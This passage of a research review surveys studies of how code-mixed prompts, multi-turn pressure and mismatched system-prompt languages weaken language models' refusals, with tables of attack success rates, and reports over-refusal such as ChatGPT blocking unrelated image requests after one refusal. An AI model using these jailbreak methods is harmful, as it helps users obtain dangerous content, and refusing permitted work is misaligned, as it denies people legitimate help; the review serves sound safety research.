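If mixing languages makes a model less likely to refuse, the harmful words in the prompt may be influencing it less. *Attributional Safety Failures in Large Language Models under Code-Mixed Perturbations* (Banerjee, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) investigated this in three small models, using prompts in English and versions that mixed English with one of ten other languages. GPT-4o judged the replies. For prompts about widely recognised harms, mixing increased the share of harmful replies in all three models.

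| Model | English prompts | Mixed prompts |
|---|---|---|
| phi-4B | 9.2% | 67.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.8% | 49.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 18.2% | 72.1% |

These increases are far larger than in most other studies. The mixed prompts may not be the only cause, because the replies to them were also in mixed language, while the replies to English prompts were in English. Nawal and colleagues found that the language of the reply can change the rate of harmful answers even when the question stays the same.

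To see which words mattered, the researchers used integrated gradients. This method estimates each word's contribution to the output by measuring how the output responds as the word's vector grows from a blank starting point to its actual value. They ranked the words in each prompt by contribution and calculated how much importance a word had lost:

loss = 1 / (rank in English) − 1 / (rank in the mixed version)

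A word that falls from first place to fourth loses 0.75, while one that falls from tenth to twentieth loses only 0.05. The measure therefore mainly reflects changes among the most influential words.

When a model replied safely to the English prompt but harmfully to the mixed version, the words that signalled harm usually ranked lower in importance in the mixed version. In one case the raw importance score was 0.92 for the English word "destruction" and 0.33 for its Hindi counterpart. When both replies were safe, or both harmful, the ranks changed little. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that mixing languages stops the harmful words from triggering the model's safety behaviour.

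The comparison does not establish that the model answered because the harmful words lost importance. Integrated gradients measure what contributed to the reply the model wrote. A refusal probably depends heavily on the words that made the request objectionable, while an answer probably draws on more of the prompt. The harmful words could therefore lose importance because the model answered, whatever its reason for answering. The groups where the ranks stayed stable were also the ones where the type of reply had not changed.

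In a further experiment on Mistral, translating only the most toxic words in a prompt produced fewer harmful replies than mixing the whole prompt. This counts against the simplest version of the explanation, that models miss harm because they overlook the harmful words in another language. If that were the reason, the two methods should have had much the same effect. With one language, 64% of replies to fully mixed prompts were harmful, compared with 28% when only the most toxic word was translated and 18% when the two most toxic words were. With another language, the figures were 76%, 51% and 39%. Translating less toxic words gave an average of 64% to 65%, compared with 72% for fully mixed prompts. The researchers infer that the context around the harmful words matters more than the words themselves.

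Misunderstanding could also have contributed. In one example, Mistral took the romanised Bengali word for "fear" to be part of the name of a gathering for devotional songs. It still wrote a hostile reply, which described people using such gatherings to intimidate their victims.

### Failing to understand and failing to refuse

Whether a misunderstood prompt counts as a safety failure depends on the scoring. *Minionese* removed replies that were very short, garbled or in an unexpected language, then counted every remaining reply that was not a refusal as a failure, so a fluent reply that misunderstood the prompt would count as one. Banerjee and colleagues counted only replies with harmful or offensive content, so a harmless misunderstanding would count as safe.

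Cohere Labs' *Mix, Fine-Tune, Break* describes a preliminary study in which volunteers tested Tiny Aya Global, a small multilingual model, on harmful prompts mixing English with Hindi or Romanian. The model refused 66% of the prompts and gave clearly harmful replies to 4%. For the remaining 30% or so, it answered in the wrong language, treated the prompt as a translation exercise or wrote something incoherent. Its failure rate is therefore 4% if only harmful replies count as failures, but 34% if every reply other than a refusal does. The team warns that safety due to confusion may not last, because a model that gets better at reading mixed text might either refuse or comply.

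Ceccatelli, Jeon and Adelani (2026), in *SpeechJBB*, separated these outcomes. They tested nine models that accept speech on 100 harmful requests and, as a control, 100 similar harmless ones. The requests were in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish, and in mixtures of every pair of these languages. GPT-4.1 classified each reply to a harmful request as a refusal, a harmful answer or a deflection, meaning an off-topic reply that neither refuses nor helps.

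| Language of the harmful request | Refusal | Deflection | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One language | 81.5% | 2.0% | 16.4% |
| English and another language | 79.3% | 3.7% | 17.0% |
| Two languages other than English | 69.8% | 9.3% | 20.9% |

Mixing English with another language made little difference. When messages mixed two languages other than English, the refusal rate was nearly 12 points lower than with a single language. Deflections (irrelevant replies) account for about 7 points of that difference and harmful answers for about 4.5.

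The results for harmless requests show that models did understand mixed-language messages less well. The share of these requests that models answered fell from 70.9% in one language to 55.7% in two languages other than English, and deflections rose from 4.6% to 16.7%. Ceccatelli and colleagues argue that misunderstanding alone should have reduced harmful answers too, since a model has to understand a request to help with it. Harmful answers increased instead, so some of the change must be a failure to refuse. The argument is strong, but the Bengali example shows that a model can partly misunderstand a request and still give a harmful reply.

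Results differed between models. Voxtral gave harmful answers to 49.8% of requests in two languages other than English and responded correctly to 68.5% of the matching harmless ones. It could evidently process much of the spoken input but often failed to refuse harmful requests. SALMoNN's harmful answers fell from 24.8% to 10.7% when languages were mixed. But it also refused 61.8% of harmless requests in a single language, so its refusals don't reliably indicate that it recognised harm.

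The split between deflections and harmful answers is less certain than the fall in refusals. Two people who checked 180 replies disagreed on 24, and 21 of those were about whether a reply was a deflection or a harmful answer. GPT-4.1 also agreed with the two people least often, at 76.7%, for requests in two languages other than English.

The comparison is also weak because the single-language average includes English, where most models were safest, while the last row of the table contains no English. Some of the increase in harmful answers may therefore come from the absence of English rather than from mixing. Comparing messages that mix French and German with messages in French alone and in German alone would separate the two effects.

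The researchers also told the models to restate an unclear request in English and check what the user meant before answering. This cut Voxtral's rate of harmful answers from 48.3% to 21.8% across all language conditions, but its refusals of harmless requests rose by 61.8 percentage points. GPT-4o gave harmful answers only slightly less often and refused 89.3% of harmless requests, up from about 11%. The instruction seems to have made both models more likely to refuse requests in general without making them much better at recognising harm.

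Some chatbots and image generators also rely on a separate filter to check prompts, and mixing languages can affect the filter even if the main model understands the text. *Going PLACES* (2026), a study of image generators, tested a filter called ShieldGemma on mixed-language prompts and their English translations. For 2.13% of the prompts, the filter classified the English version as unsafe and the mixed one as safe. Because the filter classified more than 90% of prompts as safe in either form, the missed prompts were at least a fifth of those it flagged in English.

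## How earlier turns affect a later refusal

When a user makes a threat in one message and asks a question in the next, a model can fail to connect them even if both are in English. A model that often ignores an English threat before an English question will probably also ignore it before a Swahili one, so the effect of switching languages should be measured against the failure rate in English alone. Studies of conversations in a single language show that earlier turns affect later refusals, but don't always make the model more careful.

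### Changing a single earlier turn

The cleanest way to measure the effect of an earlier turn is to change it while keeping the final request the same. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested nine commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google this way. Each of the 60 final requests asked for a critical opinion on which institution of a certain type best fitted an allegation. Jordan made each request on its own, after a harmless factual question on the same topic, after a refused request on another topic, and after a refused, more extreme version of the same request. The table shows how often four of the models answered in three of these conditions.

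| Model | Asked on its own | After a harmless question | After refusing a more extreme version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 10.8% | 65.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 0.3% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 58.8% | 41.0% | 43.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 0.7% | 1.7% |

A harmless earlier question made all nine models less willing to answer, by about 18 percentage points on average. So if a model refuses the question about dangerous foods more often after the threat, that may be partly because there was an earlier turn at all, whatever it contained. A refused request on another topic made Opus 5 and Opus 4.5 more willing to answer and five other models reliably less willing. The earlier refusal in the dog example might therefore not make every model more cautious.

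These were English opinion questions, and the answers would rarely be dangerous. Jordan also tested six of the models on requests from public benchmarks, most of which asked for something usable, such as instructions or code. On those requests, first refusing a larger request did not reliably make any model more likely to comply.

Evidence without such controls can give a different impression. Jordan cites multilingual tests by Singhania and colleagues (2025), in which the success rate of attacks fell from 54.7% to 6.6% when the model's first reply was a refusal. The first refusal may have helped the model resist later in the conversation, but models also tend to refuse the most blatant requests first, and they would probably have kept refusing those anyway.

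### Fifty replies under pressure

Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, tested three open models on two harmful requests, one for specialised medical advice and one about building weapons. A second copy of each model played a user who kept pursuing the request after a refusal. Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier, labelled each reply safe or unsafe.

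For short conversations, the researchers generated two alternatives at every turn and followed every branch to the sixth reply. For long ones, they ran 2,500 separate conversations of 51 replies each for each model and request. The table shows the share of replies that the classifier labelled safe.

| Model | Request | First reply | Sixth reply | 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
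| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

Most of the decline came within the first six replies. Salmani and Lewis warn against attributing the decline to the conversation's length alone. By the 51st reply, the user has also pursued the same request dozens of times, and the conversation contains the model's own earlier replies, many of them unsafe. A model that has already given some harmful help may continue in the same way.

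One result suggests that earlier turns affect the model's replies. As the conversations went on, the classifier generally labelled more of the simulated user's messages safe, yet the model's replies became less safe. If the model had reacted only to the latest message, its replies should have become safer. However, a mildly worded message can still pursue a harmful aim, and a hostile conversation may affect how the classifier judges the latest reply. The study also used only two requests, so it can't show how common such declines are.

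Adding meaningless text is one way to separate the effects of length and content. Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, gave four models harmful tasks to carry out with software tools, along with up to 200,000 tokens of filler. With random tokens as filler, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's rate started at about 80% and fell to about 10% according to the paper's abstract, but by half according to its results section. GPT-5's refusal rate stayed high throughout.

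Length alone can therefore make a model refuse more or less often. But 200,000 tokens is far more than an ordinary chat contains, and both GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast also became much worse at harmless tasks. The researchers suspect that something other than safety training caused some of the extra refusals.

### Four ways of presenting the history

In *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, Husieva and Alvarez (2026) examined the internal vectors of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B to find out whether models stop recognising a danger or recognise it but stop acting on it. They used three automated methods for drawing harmful answers out of a model over several turns, in which individual messages can look fairly innocent. For comparison, they generated harmless conversations on matching topics.

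To find out where evidence of harm appears in a conversation, the researchers presented the history in four ways at each turn.

| History | What the model receives | What it helps to test |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Every turn so far | How readable harm is with all the evidence present |
| None | Only the user's latest message | Whether the latest message reveals the harm by itself |
| Neutral | Harmless filler turns, then the harmful goal in plain words | Whether position in a conversation matters without a harmful build-up |
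| Compressed | The whole conversation joined into one user message | Whether the boundaries between turns matter |

In the dog example, the full history would contain the threat, the refusal and the question about foods. With no history, the model would receive only the question.

The researchers computed harmfulness directions as in the studies of single messages, and used the AUC to measure how well these directions separated harmful from harmless conversations. Separation improved from early to late turns and was strongest in the middle and later layers. It was consistently best with the full history and generally worse without the earlier turns, so the models' representation of harm seems to draw on earlier messages as well as the latest one.

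Joining the conversation into one message also generally made harm harder to detect, even though the words were the same. Results from single code-switched messages may therefore not apply to conversations that change language between turns.

Husieva and Alvarez then looked for a signal related to refusal. They took the vectors at the marker that ends the user's turn and subtracted the average for failed attacks from the average for successful ones. The resulting direction was only weakly aligned with the harmfulness directions, which fits the earlier evidence that harmfulness and refusal are separate signals. They infer that attacks spread over several turns do not work by hiding harm from the model, which represents the harm more clearly by the end but may still answer.

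That interpretation is plausible, but the study is correlational. Husieva and Alvarez did not change the models' vectors to see whether refusals changed, and they say steering or patching experiments should come next. They acknowledge that the results may also arise because later messages in an attack are more explicit. The harmful conversations were attacks and the harmless ones ordinary dialogues, so the direction could partly reflect a manipulative way of asking. The refusal-related direction is also only a proxy for whether an attack fails, because an attack can fail without a refusal, for example when the model gives a useless answer.

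In an earlier study that seems to conflict with this result, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2025) found that as an attack progressed, Llama-3-8B's representations of its own replies moved closer to those of harmless text. They examined only five hand-built attacks and measured representations of the reply instead of the user's message. Both results could be right if a model represents the user's message as harmful but its own reply as acceptable.

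For the dog example, the results suggest that a model can carry evidence of danger from one turn to a later one in the same language. They do not show that this evidence leads to a refusal, and no conversation in the study changed language partway through.

### Remembering a rule and obeying it

The safety state can also be a rule, which is easier to study because researchers can ask the model what the rule is. Zhu and Yuan (2026) did this in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, using a test named StateTrack-Bench. Each conversation begins with a rule, such as never recommending a product over $50. The next several turns cover related topics without repeating the rule.

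The researchers then fork the conversation into two separate copies. In one, the user makes another ordinary request, and a judge checks whether the model follows the rule. In the other, the user asks the model to list its current instructions. Because the copies are separate, the question about instructions cannot prompt the model to follow the rule in the first copy.

Seven models took 125 tests each, at points between the third and twelfth turns. Their success rates ranged from 62.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 100% for DeepSeek-v4-Flash, and the other five all scored above 90%. The models failed 79 of the 875 tests. In 70 of those, the model could still restate the rule in the other copy:

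share recalled but not obeyed = 70 / 79 = 88.6%

Gemini accounted for 47 of the failures, but the share was still 84.4% without it. In one example, GPT-5.4 recommended $349 headphones eight turns after the user set a $50 limit. If safety rules behave the same way, helping models remember them better would prevent only a minority of failures.

But StateTrack-Bench mostly tested rules about format, numbers, personas and facts, and some of these are hard to follow for reasons unrelated to persistence. In a follow-up with six models and conversations of up to 50 turns, the models restated every numerical rule at turn 50 but obeyed only 79.2% of them. All five failures involved counting something in the model's own reply. A model that miscounts its words may still be applying the rule. Refusing to help poison a dog requires no counting, so these failures may not show how well such a refusal would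 persist.

A reply passed only if it followed the rule and satisfied the user's latest request, so some of the 79 failures may have been incomplete answers that broke no rule. In a separate check of ten replies per model, all ten of GPT-5.4's replies obeyed the rule, but only eight passed.

Asking a model to state a rule is also an imperfect test of whether it remembers the rule. In the same check, Claude Sonnet 4.6 obeyed the rule in six of its ten tests but restated it in only one. In at least one case, it followed the rule in one copy and refused to state it in the other. A model that remembers its instructions may therefore fail the recall question because it declines to disclose them.

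Conversation length had a much smaller effect in StateTrack-Bench than in the conversations Salmani and Lewis studied. Average success was 90.9% at the third turn and 90.0% at the twelfth. In a smaller test of longer conversations, GPT-5.4's success rate fell from 96.0% at turn 12 to 82.5% at turn 50, and Gemini's fell from 54.0% to 32.5%. Repeated requests for something forbidden, which StateTrack-Bench did not include, may explain much of the steep early decline in Salmani and Lewis's results, although the two studies also used different models and tasks.

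Zhu and Yuan also translated 30 of the tests into Chinese and Japanese and gave them to three models.

| Language of the conversation | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 63.3% | 90.0% | 93.3% |
| Chinese | 56.7% | 86.7% | 90.0% |
| Japanese | 53.3% | 83.3% | 86.7% |

All three models did slightly worse outside English. Each of the 30 tests counts for 3.3 points, so GPT-5.4 failed only one more test in Chinese than in English and two more in Japanese. Each conversation stayed in one language, so the pilot measured the effect of the language itself and provides no evidence about switching.

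### When caution lasts too long

A model should also stop applying a rule once the user has validly withdrawn or changed it. Zhu and Yuan tested 35 conversations where this had happened, and the models followed the old rule in only one. When the researchers inserted a reminder that still contained the old rule, the models followed the old rule in 26 of the 35. Repeating a rule can therefore help a model keep following it, but can also make the model follow a rule that is out of date. *StateWise* (2026) addresses this problem by training models to track rules as they change.

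A model may also need to revise its caution about a user's aims. In *Useless but Safe?*, Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 398 requests that looked harmful but came from simulated users with harmless aims. In some conversations, the user explained their aim. In others, the user only protested, rephrased the request or made a remark such as "I see". When a model's first reply contained none of the useful information, later replies supplied little of it unless the user explained their aim.

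Explanations also led to more harmful replies. The share of conversations containing at least one rose from 7.9% after the first reply to 12.2% by the end for Claude Haiku 4.5, and from 9.4% to 65.0% for Qwen3-Next-80B. Part of this increase is a matter of arithmetic, because more replies give a model more chances to fail. Conversations contained four replies on average. If each had an independent 10% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful reply would be

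1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34%

even if the model never became less careful. Conversations of the same lengths without an explanation provide a fairer comparison. On a scale from 1 to 5, the most harmful reply in a conversation with Qwen3-Next-80B scored 3.9 on average when the user explained and 3.3 when the user didn't. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the scores were 2.1 and 1.7.

In the dog example, the user might follow the threat by explaining in Swahili that he has just bought a puppy. The explanation would be reasonable coming from most people but should count for less from someone who has just threatened to poison a dog. Zheng and colleagues did not test this situation, since all their users had harmless aims.

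After refusing one request, a model can also refuse later ones that do not raise the same concern. DeVilling (2026), in *The Violation State*, documented this in ChatGPT's web interface, where the model was listed as GPT-5.1. In 30 conversations, DeVilling uploaded a watermarked photograph of a property and asked ChatGPT to remove the text. After ChatGPT refused, DeVilling asked for a new picture of the room that did not copy the photograph, and ChatGPT refused that too.

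In each conversation, DeVilling then requested four unrelated images: a kitchen, a bedroom, an abstract pattern and a coffee cup. ChatGPT refused 116 of these 120 requests. In ten control conversations that began with the same four requests, it produced all 40 images. In the blocked conversations, it still wrote a short computer program whenever DeVilling asked, so the block affected images but not text. Starting a new conversation removed the block.

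DeVilling suggests two explanations. The product may set a flag after a copyright violation and then reject every later image request in that conversation. Alternatively, a filter may check the whole conversation before each image request and treat the new request as part of the earlier violation. The four images that ChatGPT did produce fit the second explanation better, since a flag should have blocked them. In 13 conversations, ChatGPT's replies attributed the refusal to the earlier requests, but a model's account of why a product refused a request is weak evidence.

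The controls included neither the photograph nor the refused requests, so the upload alone might have caused the block. One person ran all the conversations on a single day in November 2025, and OpenAI may have changed the product since.

The case is still relevant to tests of language switching because a chatbot's caution may come from software around the model. Researchers who test only the finished product could mistake the effect of a persistent flag for the model's response to an earlier threat. DeVilling did not test a language switch, but the two explanations predict different results after one. A flag would block the next image request in any language, whereas a filter that checks the conversation would have to connect a violation in one language with a request in another.

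## Conversations whose parts are in different languages

No published study seems to set up a threat or a refusal in one language and then test the model's caution in another. The nearest experiments change the language of the last question in a memory test, the instruction to a phone assistant, or a system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation). Their results conflict on whether a mismatch between languages does harm by itself.

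### Which language the model answers in

*Query-Following vs Context-Anchoring* (Kim, Li Chen and Sotnikova, 2026) tested five models on 182 conversations from MultiChallenge, an English benchmark. In 113 of them, the model has to recall and connect facts that the user mentioned in different turns. In the other 69, it has to keep following an instruction from the first turn. For example, one user asks for a list of sociological issues with at most four words per theory, then asks how cultural values shape behaviour, and the model should still keep to the four-word limit.

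The researchers translated the conversations, which have a median of seven turns, into German, Chinese, Spanish and Arabic with Google Translate. GPT-4o-mini then compared the translated turns with the originals and corrected about 18% of them. They ran each conversation in four versions: all in English, all in the other language, in English with the last question in the other language, and in the other language with the last question in English. The table shows how often the reply was in the language of the last question, averaged over the four languages.

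| Model | From English to another language | From another language to English |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.6% | 95.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.3% | 73.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96.1% | 7.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 88.3% | 51.9% |
| Command R+ | 89.3% | 0.8% |

When users switched from English to another language, the models mostly replied in the new language. When users returned to English, GPT-5 switched back too, while Claude Opus 4.5 and Command R+ nearly always kept replying in the earlier language. Kim and colleagues call replying in the language of the latest message query-following, and staying in the earlier language context-anchoring. They suggest that context-anchoring might come from training models to be consistent, but they did not test this.

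The label "context-anchoring" fits Claude only in part, since it did not keep answering in English when the user switched from English to another language. Its behaviour was mixed when the user switched between two other languages. It answered in the new language 81.3% of the time when the user went from Spanish to Arabic, but only 19.2% of the time from Arabic to Spanish. GPT-5 followed the user at least 96% of the time in all four pairs without English.

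The number of turns also mattered for some models. After the conversation returned to English, Gemini 3 Pro replied in English in 82.4% of conversations with three to five turns and 60.9% of those with eleven or more. GPT-5's rate did not change reliably with the number of turns.

Kim and colleagues then added a system prompt telling the model always to reply in the language of the user's latest message. It made almost no difference. After a return to English, Claude's rate went from 7.7% to 7.1%, Command R+'s from 0.8% to 0.7% and GPT-5's from 95.1% to 94.0%. They concluded that simple instructions do not easily override these tendencies. However, they tried only one wording, which left the model to identify the language. In tests by Oh and colleagues, naming the language in the prompt worked nearly every time.

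These policies on reply language complicate safety tests, because the language can affect whether a model refuses. If a user made a threat in Spanish and then asked a question in English, GPT-5 would probably answer in English and Claude Opus 4.5 in Spanish. All five models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may follow different policies.

### Whether the earlier turns still counted

The same experiment also measured whether the models completed the task. GPT-4o judged each reply against a criterion written for that conversation, such as keeping to four words. Kim and colleagues report that accuracy stayed stable and conclude that switching languages does not impair performance.

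Their four versions make it possible to estimate the switch cost for these tasks. Let A be a model's accuracy, with the language of the earlier turns as the first subscript and the language of the last question as the second. E stands for English and X for the other language:

switch cost = (A_EE + A_XX) / 2 − (A_EX + A_XE) / 2

Both sides of the subtraction use each language equally often in the earlier turns and equally often in the last question. A model's general weakness in one language therefore cancels out, provided that the effects of the earlier turns and the last question are additive. The last column of the table applies this formula to the published averages.

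| Model | All English | All in the other language | English, then the other | The other, then English | Switch cost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.1% | 58.7% | 59.2% | 52.5% | 2.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.4% | 70.1% | 70.9% | 70.4% | 0.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54.4% | 48.5% | 48.9% | 49.9% | 2.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 50.0% | 40.3% | 42.9% | 37.7% | 4.9 |
| Command R+ | 15.9% | 11.3% | 15.0% | 11.4% | 0.4 |

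DeepSeek-V3.1's accuracy fell 12.3 points, from 50.0% in English to 37.7% after a switch back to English. But it was 40.3% when the whole conversation was in another language, so most of the fall can be explained without the switch. The switch itself lowered accuracy by an estimated 4.9 points, the largest drop among the five models. Gemini 3 Pro's drop was practically zero. Command R+ did so badly in every version that it had little room to get worse.

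It is hard to tell whether these losses in accuracy are real, because Kim and colleagues give no statistical test for accuracy and repeated only the Spanish-to-English version, three times each for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The standard deviation between runs was 0.5 points for GPT-5 and 3.0 for Gemini. GPT-5's loss does look real, since it averaged 50.2% over its three runs, about 7 points below its score when the whole conversation was in Spanish or in English.

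A 2-point drop in accuracy after a language switch could easily be an accident. The three GPT-5 runs received the same verdict on only 66.5% of the conversations. Accuracy also seems sensitive to small changes in the prompt. When the researchers added their instruction about the reply language, GPT-5's accuracy after a switch from Chinese to English rose from 50.5% to 57.7%, although it still replied in English about as often as before.

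Large losses therefore seem unlikely for these tasks and languages, but small ones remain possible. That is moderately good news for the dog example, where part of the model's task is to recall a fact from an earlier turn and connect it to a new question. The tests did not involve safety, though. A model might remember a threat and still answer, just as models in StateTrack-Bench restated rules they had just broken. All four languages also have plenty of training text, and the researchers wrote the earlier turns into the prompt in advance, so the models were continuing from replies they had not produced.

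### English instructions and Chinese screens

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a larger effect in an experiment on phone assistants that does concern safety. For *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, they collected 700 risky moments from real use of more than 130 Chinese apps. At each one, a model receives the user's instruction, the recent actions and the current screen, and chooses the next action. In one case, the user has asked for a song and the screen shows a subscription page. Asking the user before paying is safe, tapping the subscribe button is unsafe, and anything else, such as scrolling aimlessly, counts as no useful action.

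On a subset of 200 moments, the researchers translated only the instruction into English and left the screens in Chinese.

| Model | Safe: Chinese instruction | Safe: English instruction | Unsafe: Chinese instruction | Unsafe: English instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.5% | 47.0% | 7.5% | 20.5% |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 56.0% | 45.0% | 14.5% | 20.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.5% | 40.0% | 8.5% | 17.5% |
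| GPT-5.5 | 53.3% | 43.0% | 9.0% | 20.0% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 33.0% | 29.0% | 25.5% | 20.0% |

Safe actions became less common in all five models, and unsafe actions at least doubled in three of them. Tang and colleagues mainly discuss the share of moments with no useful action, which changed by between −0.7 and +9.5 points. This change cannot account for most of the lost safety. The safe share of Gemini's relevant actions, for example, fell from 89% to 70%. Kimi was the exception, as it mostly became less able to act and its relevant actions became slightly safer.

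In every model, translating the instruction reduced safe actions more than removing the list of recent actions did. Removing the list reduced Gemini's safe actions only to 58.3%.

Models are usually safest in English, so it is surprising that an English instruction made them less careful. They may have struggled to connect an English instruction with a Chinese screen, or English instructions may make these models readier to act on a phone, whatever language the screen is in. The translation could also have blurred what the user had authorised. For example, asking an assistant to draft a message does not permit it to send one. The researchers had no English screens, so they could not separate the effect of mismatched languages from the effect of English instructions.

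The setting also differs from a conversation because the two languages reach the model at the same time, and the risk usually comes from what is on the screen rather than from something the user said earlier.

### The language of the dangerous part

Zhou and colleagues tested the combinations that the phone experiment lacked, although only in single messages. In each harmful request, they translated the instruction, the harmful act, both or neither. The harmful answers give a clearer picture than the refusals, so the table shows the share of replies that the study's main judge rated as usable harmful help. The other language was Spanish.

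| Part of the request in Spanish | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek | Mistral Small 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3.2% | 2.1% | 11.1% |
| Instruction only | 3.7% | 5.3% | 11.6% |
| Harmful act only | 9.6% | 10.0% | 22.6% |
| Both | 10.1% | 8.9% | 21.6% |

The language of the harmful act mattered most. Translating only the harmful act into Spanish at least doubled the rate in all three models, and translating the instruction as well made little further difference. Translating only the instruction barely changed the results for Gemini and Mistral.

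A language mismatch between the two parts had little effect by itself. Gemini's average rate of harmful answers was 6.7% both in the two rows with matching languages and in the two mixed rows. Mistral's was 16.4% with matching languages and 17.1% with mixed ones. DeepSeek's rose from 5.5% to 7.7%, but the interaction between the two parts' languages was statistically reliable only for its refusals, not for its harmful answers. GPT-5.4-mini almost never gave harmful help in any version.

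These results have two limitations. The words joining the parts stayed in English throughout, so no version was wholly in Spanish. The description of the harmful act was usually longer than the instruction, so translating it changed more of the message. In Chinese, the descriptions averaged about 14 characters and the instructions about 5.

If conversations behave in the same way, a model should respond more safely to a threat in English followed by a question in Swahili than to a threat in Swahili followed by a question in English. Nobody seems to have tested this.

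Work on Swiss criminal rulings gives better evidence that a mismatch can matter. Wuhrmann and colleagues asked models to translate or summarise passages, writing the instruction either in the passage's language or in the language they wanted the answer in. They kept the content the same and used German, French, Italian and English in every role, so a weakness in one language cannot easily explain the result.

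Models refused more often when the instruction was in the same language as the passage. The odds of refusal were about 1.6 times as high for Llama 3.3 and 2.6 times as high for GPT-OSS. At those ratios, a model that refused 5% of requests when the languages differed would refuse about 8% or 12% when they matched. These refusals were mistakes, but mixing languages would be dangerous if it also made models less likely to refuse when they should.

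Whenever the instruction and the passage were in different languages, the requested answer was in the same language as the instruction. So the models may have refused less because the instruction and the answer shared a language, rather than because the instruction and the passage did not.

### Rules in one language and requests in another

Developers often write system prompts in English and serve users who write in other languages, so the developer's rules and the user's requests are probably often in different languages.

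In *Imperative Interference*, Mason (2026) tested the opposite arrangement. Mason had Gemini Flash 2.0 translate the system prompt of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, into Mandarin, French and Spanish, while the user always wrote in English. Mason used 22 test messages, each tried three times, to check whether models followed particular rules, such as not estimating how long work would take. A score of 1 means perfect adherence.

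| Model | Rules in English | Rules in Mandarin | Rules in French | Rules in Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.853 | 0.783 | 0.774 | 0.736 |
| Gemini Flash 2.0 | 0.781 | 0.765 | 0.693 | 0.755 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.799 | 0.786 | 0.771 | 0.757 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.726 | 0.819 | 0.753 | 0.788 |

Three of the four models did best when the rules were in the user's language, but Mistral did worst in that case. Average adherence across the four was 0.79 for English and Mandarin, 0.76 for Spanish and 0.75 for French, so a different language lowered it only slightly.

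Scores on single rules changed much more than the averages did. One rule barred the assistant from using its to-do list while saving code. Haiku always followed it in English and never in Mandarin, while Gemini did the reverse. Some changes clearly came from the translation. Haiku's score on a rule about using a tool called Explore fell from 1.00 to 0.22 in Spanish, where the translation had turned the tool's name into the ordinary verb *explorar*. Another of its scores doubled in Mandarin after the translator put the word for "prefer" in bold.

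Mason proposes that commands carry different social force in different languages, and that models have learned these differences. As evidence, Mason reports that when the to-do rule was rewritten as a list of facts, such as that the to-do tool was disabled, the variation between languages fell by 81% and Haiku's score in Mandarin rose from 0 to 1. But a plain list is also easier to understand than a chain of conditions, so clarity could explain the improvement just as well. For some of the rules, the model under test also judged its own output.

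Mason's tests never put both the rules and the user's message in Spanish, so they cannot separate the effect of a language mismatch from the effect of Spanish rules. They also cover ordinary working habits rather than safety. Nawal and colleagues come closer to solving both problems. They gave models harmful requests that included a web address and recorded whether the model fetched the page. An English system prompt told the model to check that a request was appropriate and safe before using the fetching tool. When the request was in Swahili, the model therefore had to apply an English safety rule to a Swahili message.

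The rule worked less well outside English. Four closed models fetched the page for 39.1% of the harmful requests in English, 43.7% on average in Chinese and Hindi, and 70.9% in Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole. They fetched the page for about 95% of harmless requests in both English and Igbo, so they were not simply more likely to use the tool in Igbo. Failure to understand the requests cannot fully explain the change either, because these models correctly summarised 90.8% of the Swahili requests in a separate test.

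The most obvious possible cause is the mismatch between an English rule and a Swahili request. To test this, Nawal and colleagues translated the system prompt and the tool description into the language of the request.

| Language of the harmful request | Page fetched: English system prompt | Page fetched: translated system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 41.7% | 47.5% |
| Hindi | 26.7% | 37.9% |
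| Igbo | 52.7% | 64.9% |
| Swahili | 41.7% | 52.9% |

Matching the languages of the rule and the request made the models less safe in all four cases, and each drop in safety was statistically significant. An English rule protected better against a Swahili request than the same rule in Swahili. These results are the strongest evidence against the idea that a change of language is itself the problem, and they fit the view that models' caution works best in English and at least partly persists when the user writes in another language.

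It is unclear whether this result applies to conversations, because the researchers tested a general rule placed directly before a single request, with no earlier turns. They also translated the safety rule together with the text that offers the tool, so the Swahili version may have weakened the warning or made the offer more persuasive.

The Swiss study gives some reason to take the latter possibility seriously. A one-sentence system prompt stating that the model was working for a court halved Llama 3.3's refusals on a sample of difficult requests, and such prompts reduced refusals further when they were in the language of the request. Wuhrmann and colleagues ran each prompt only once, on one model, and say that a larger analysis is needed. The system prompt in the web-page experiment encouraged the model both to act and to hold back, and perhaps both effects are stronger when a system prompt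 is in the user's own language.

### Safety tests over several turns

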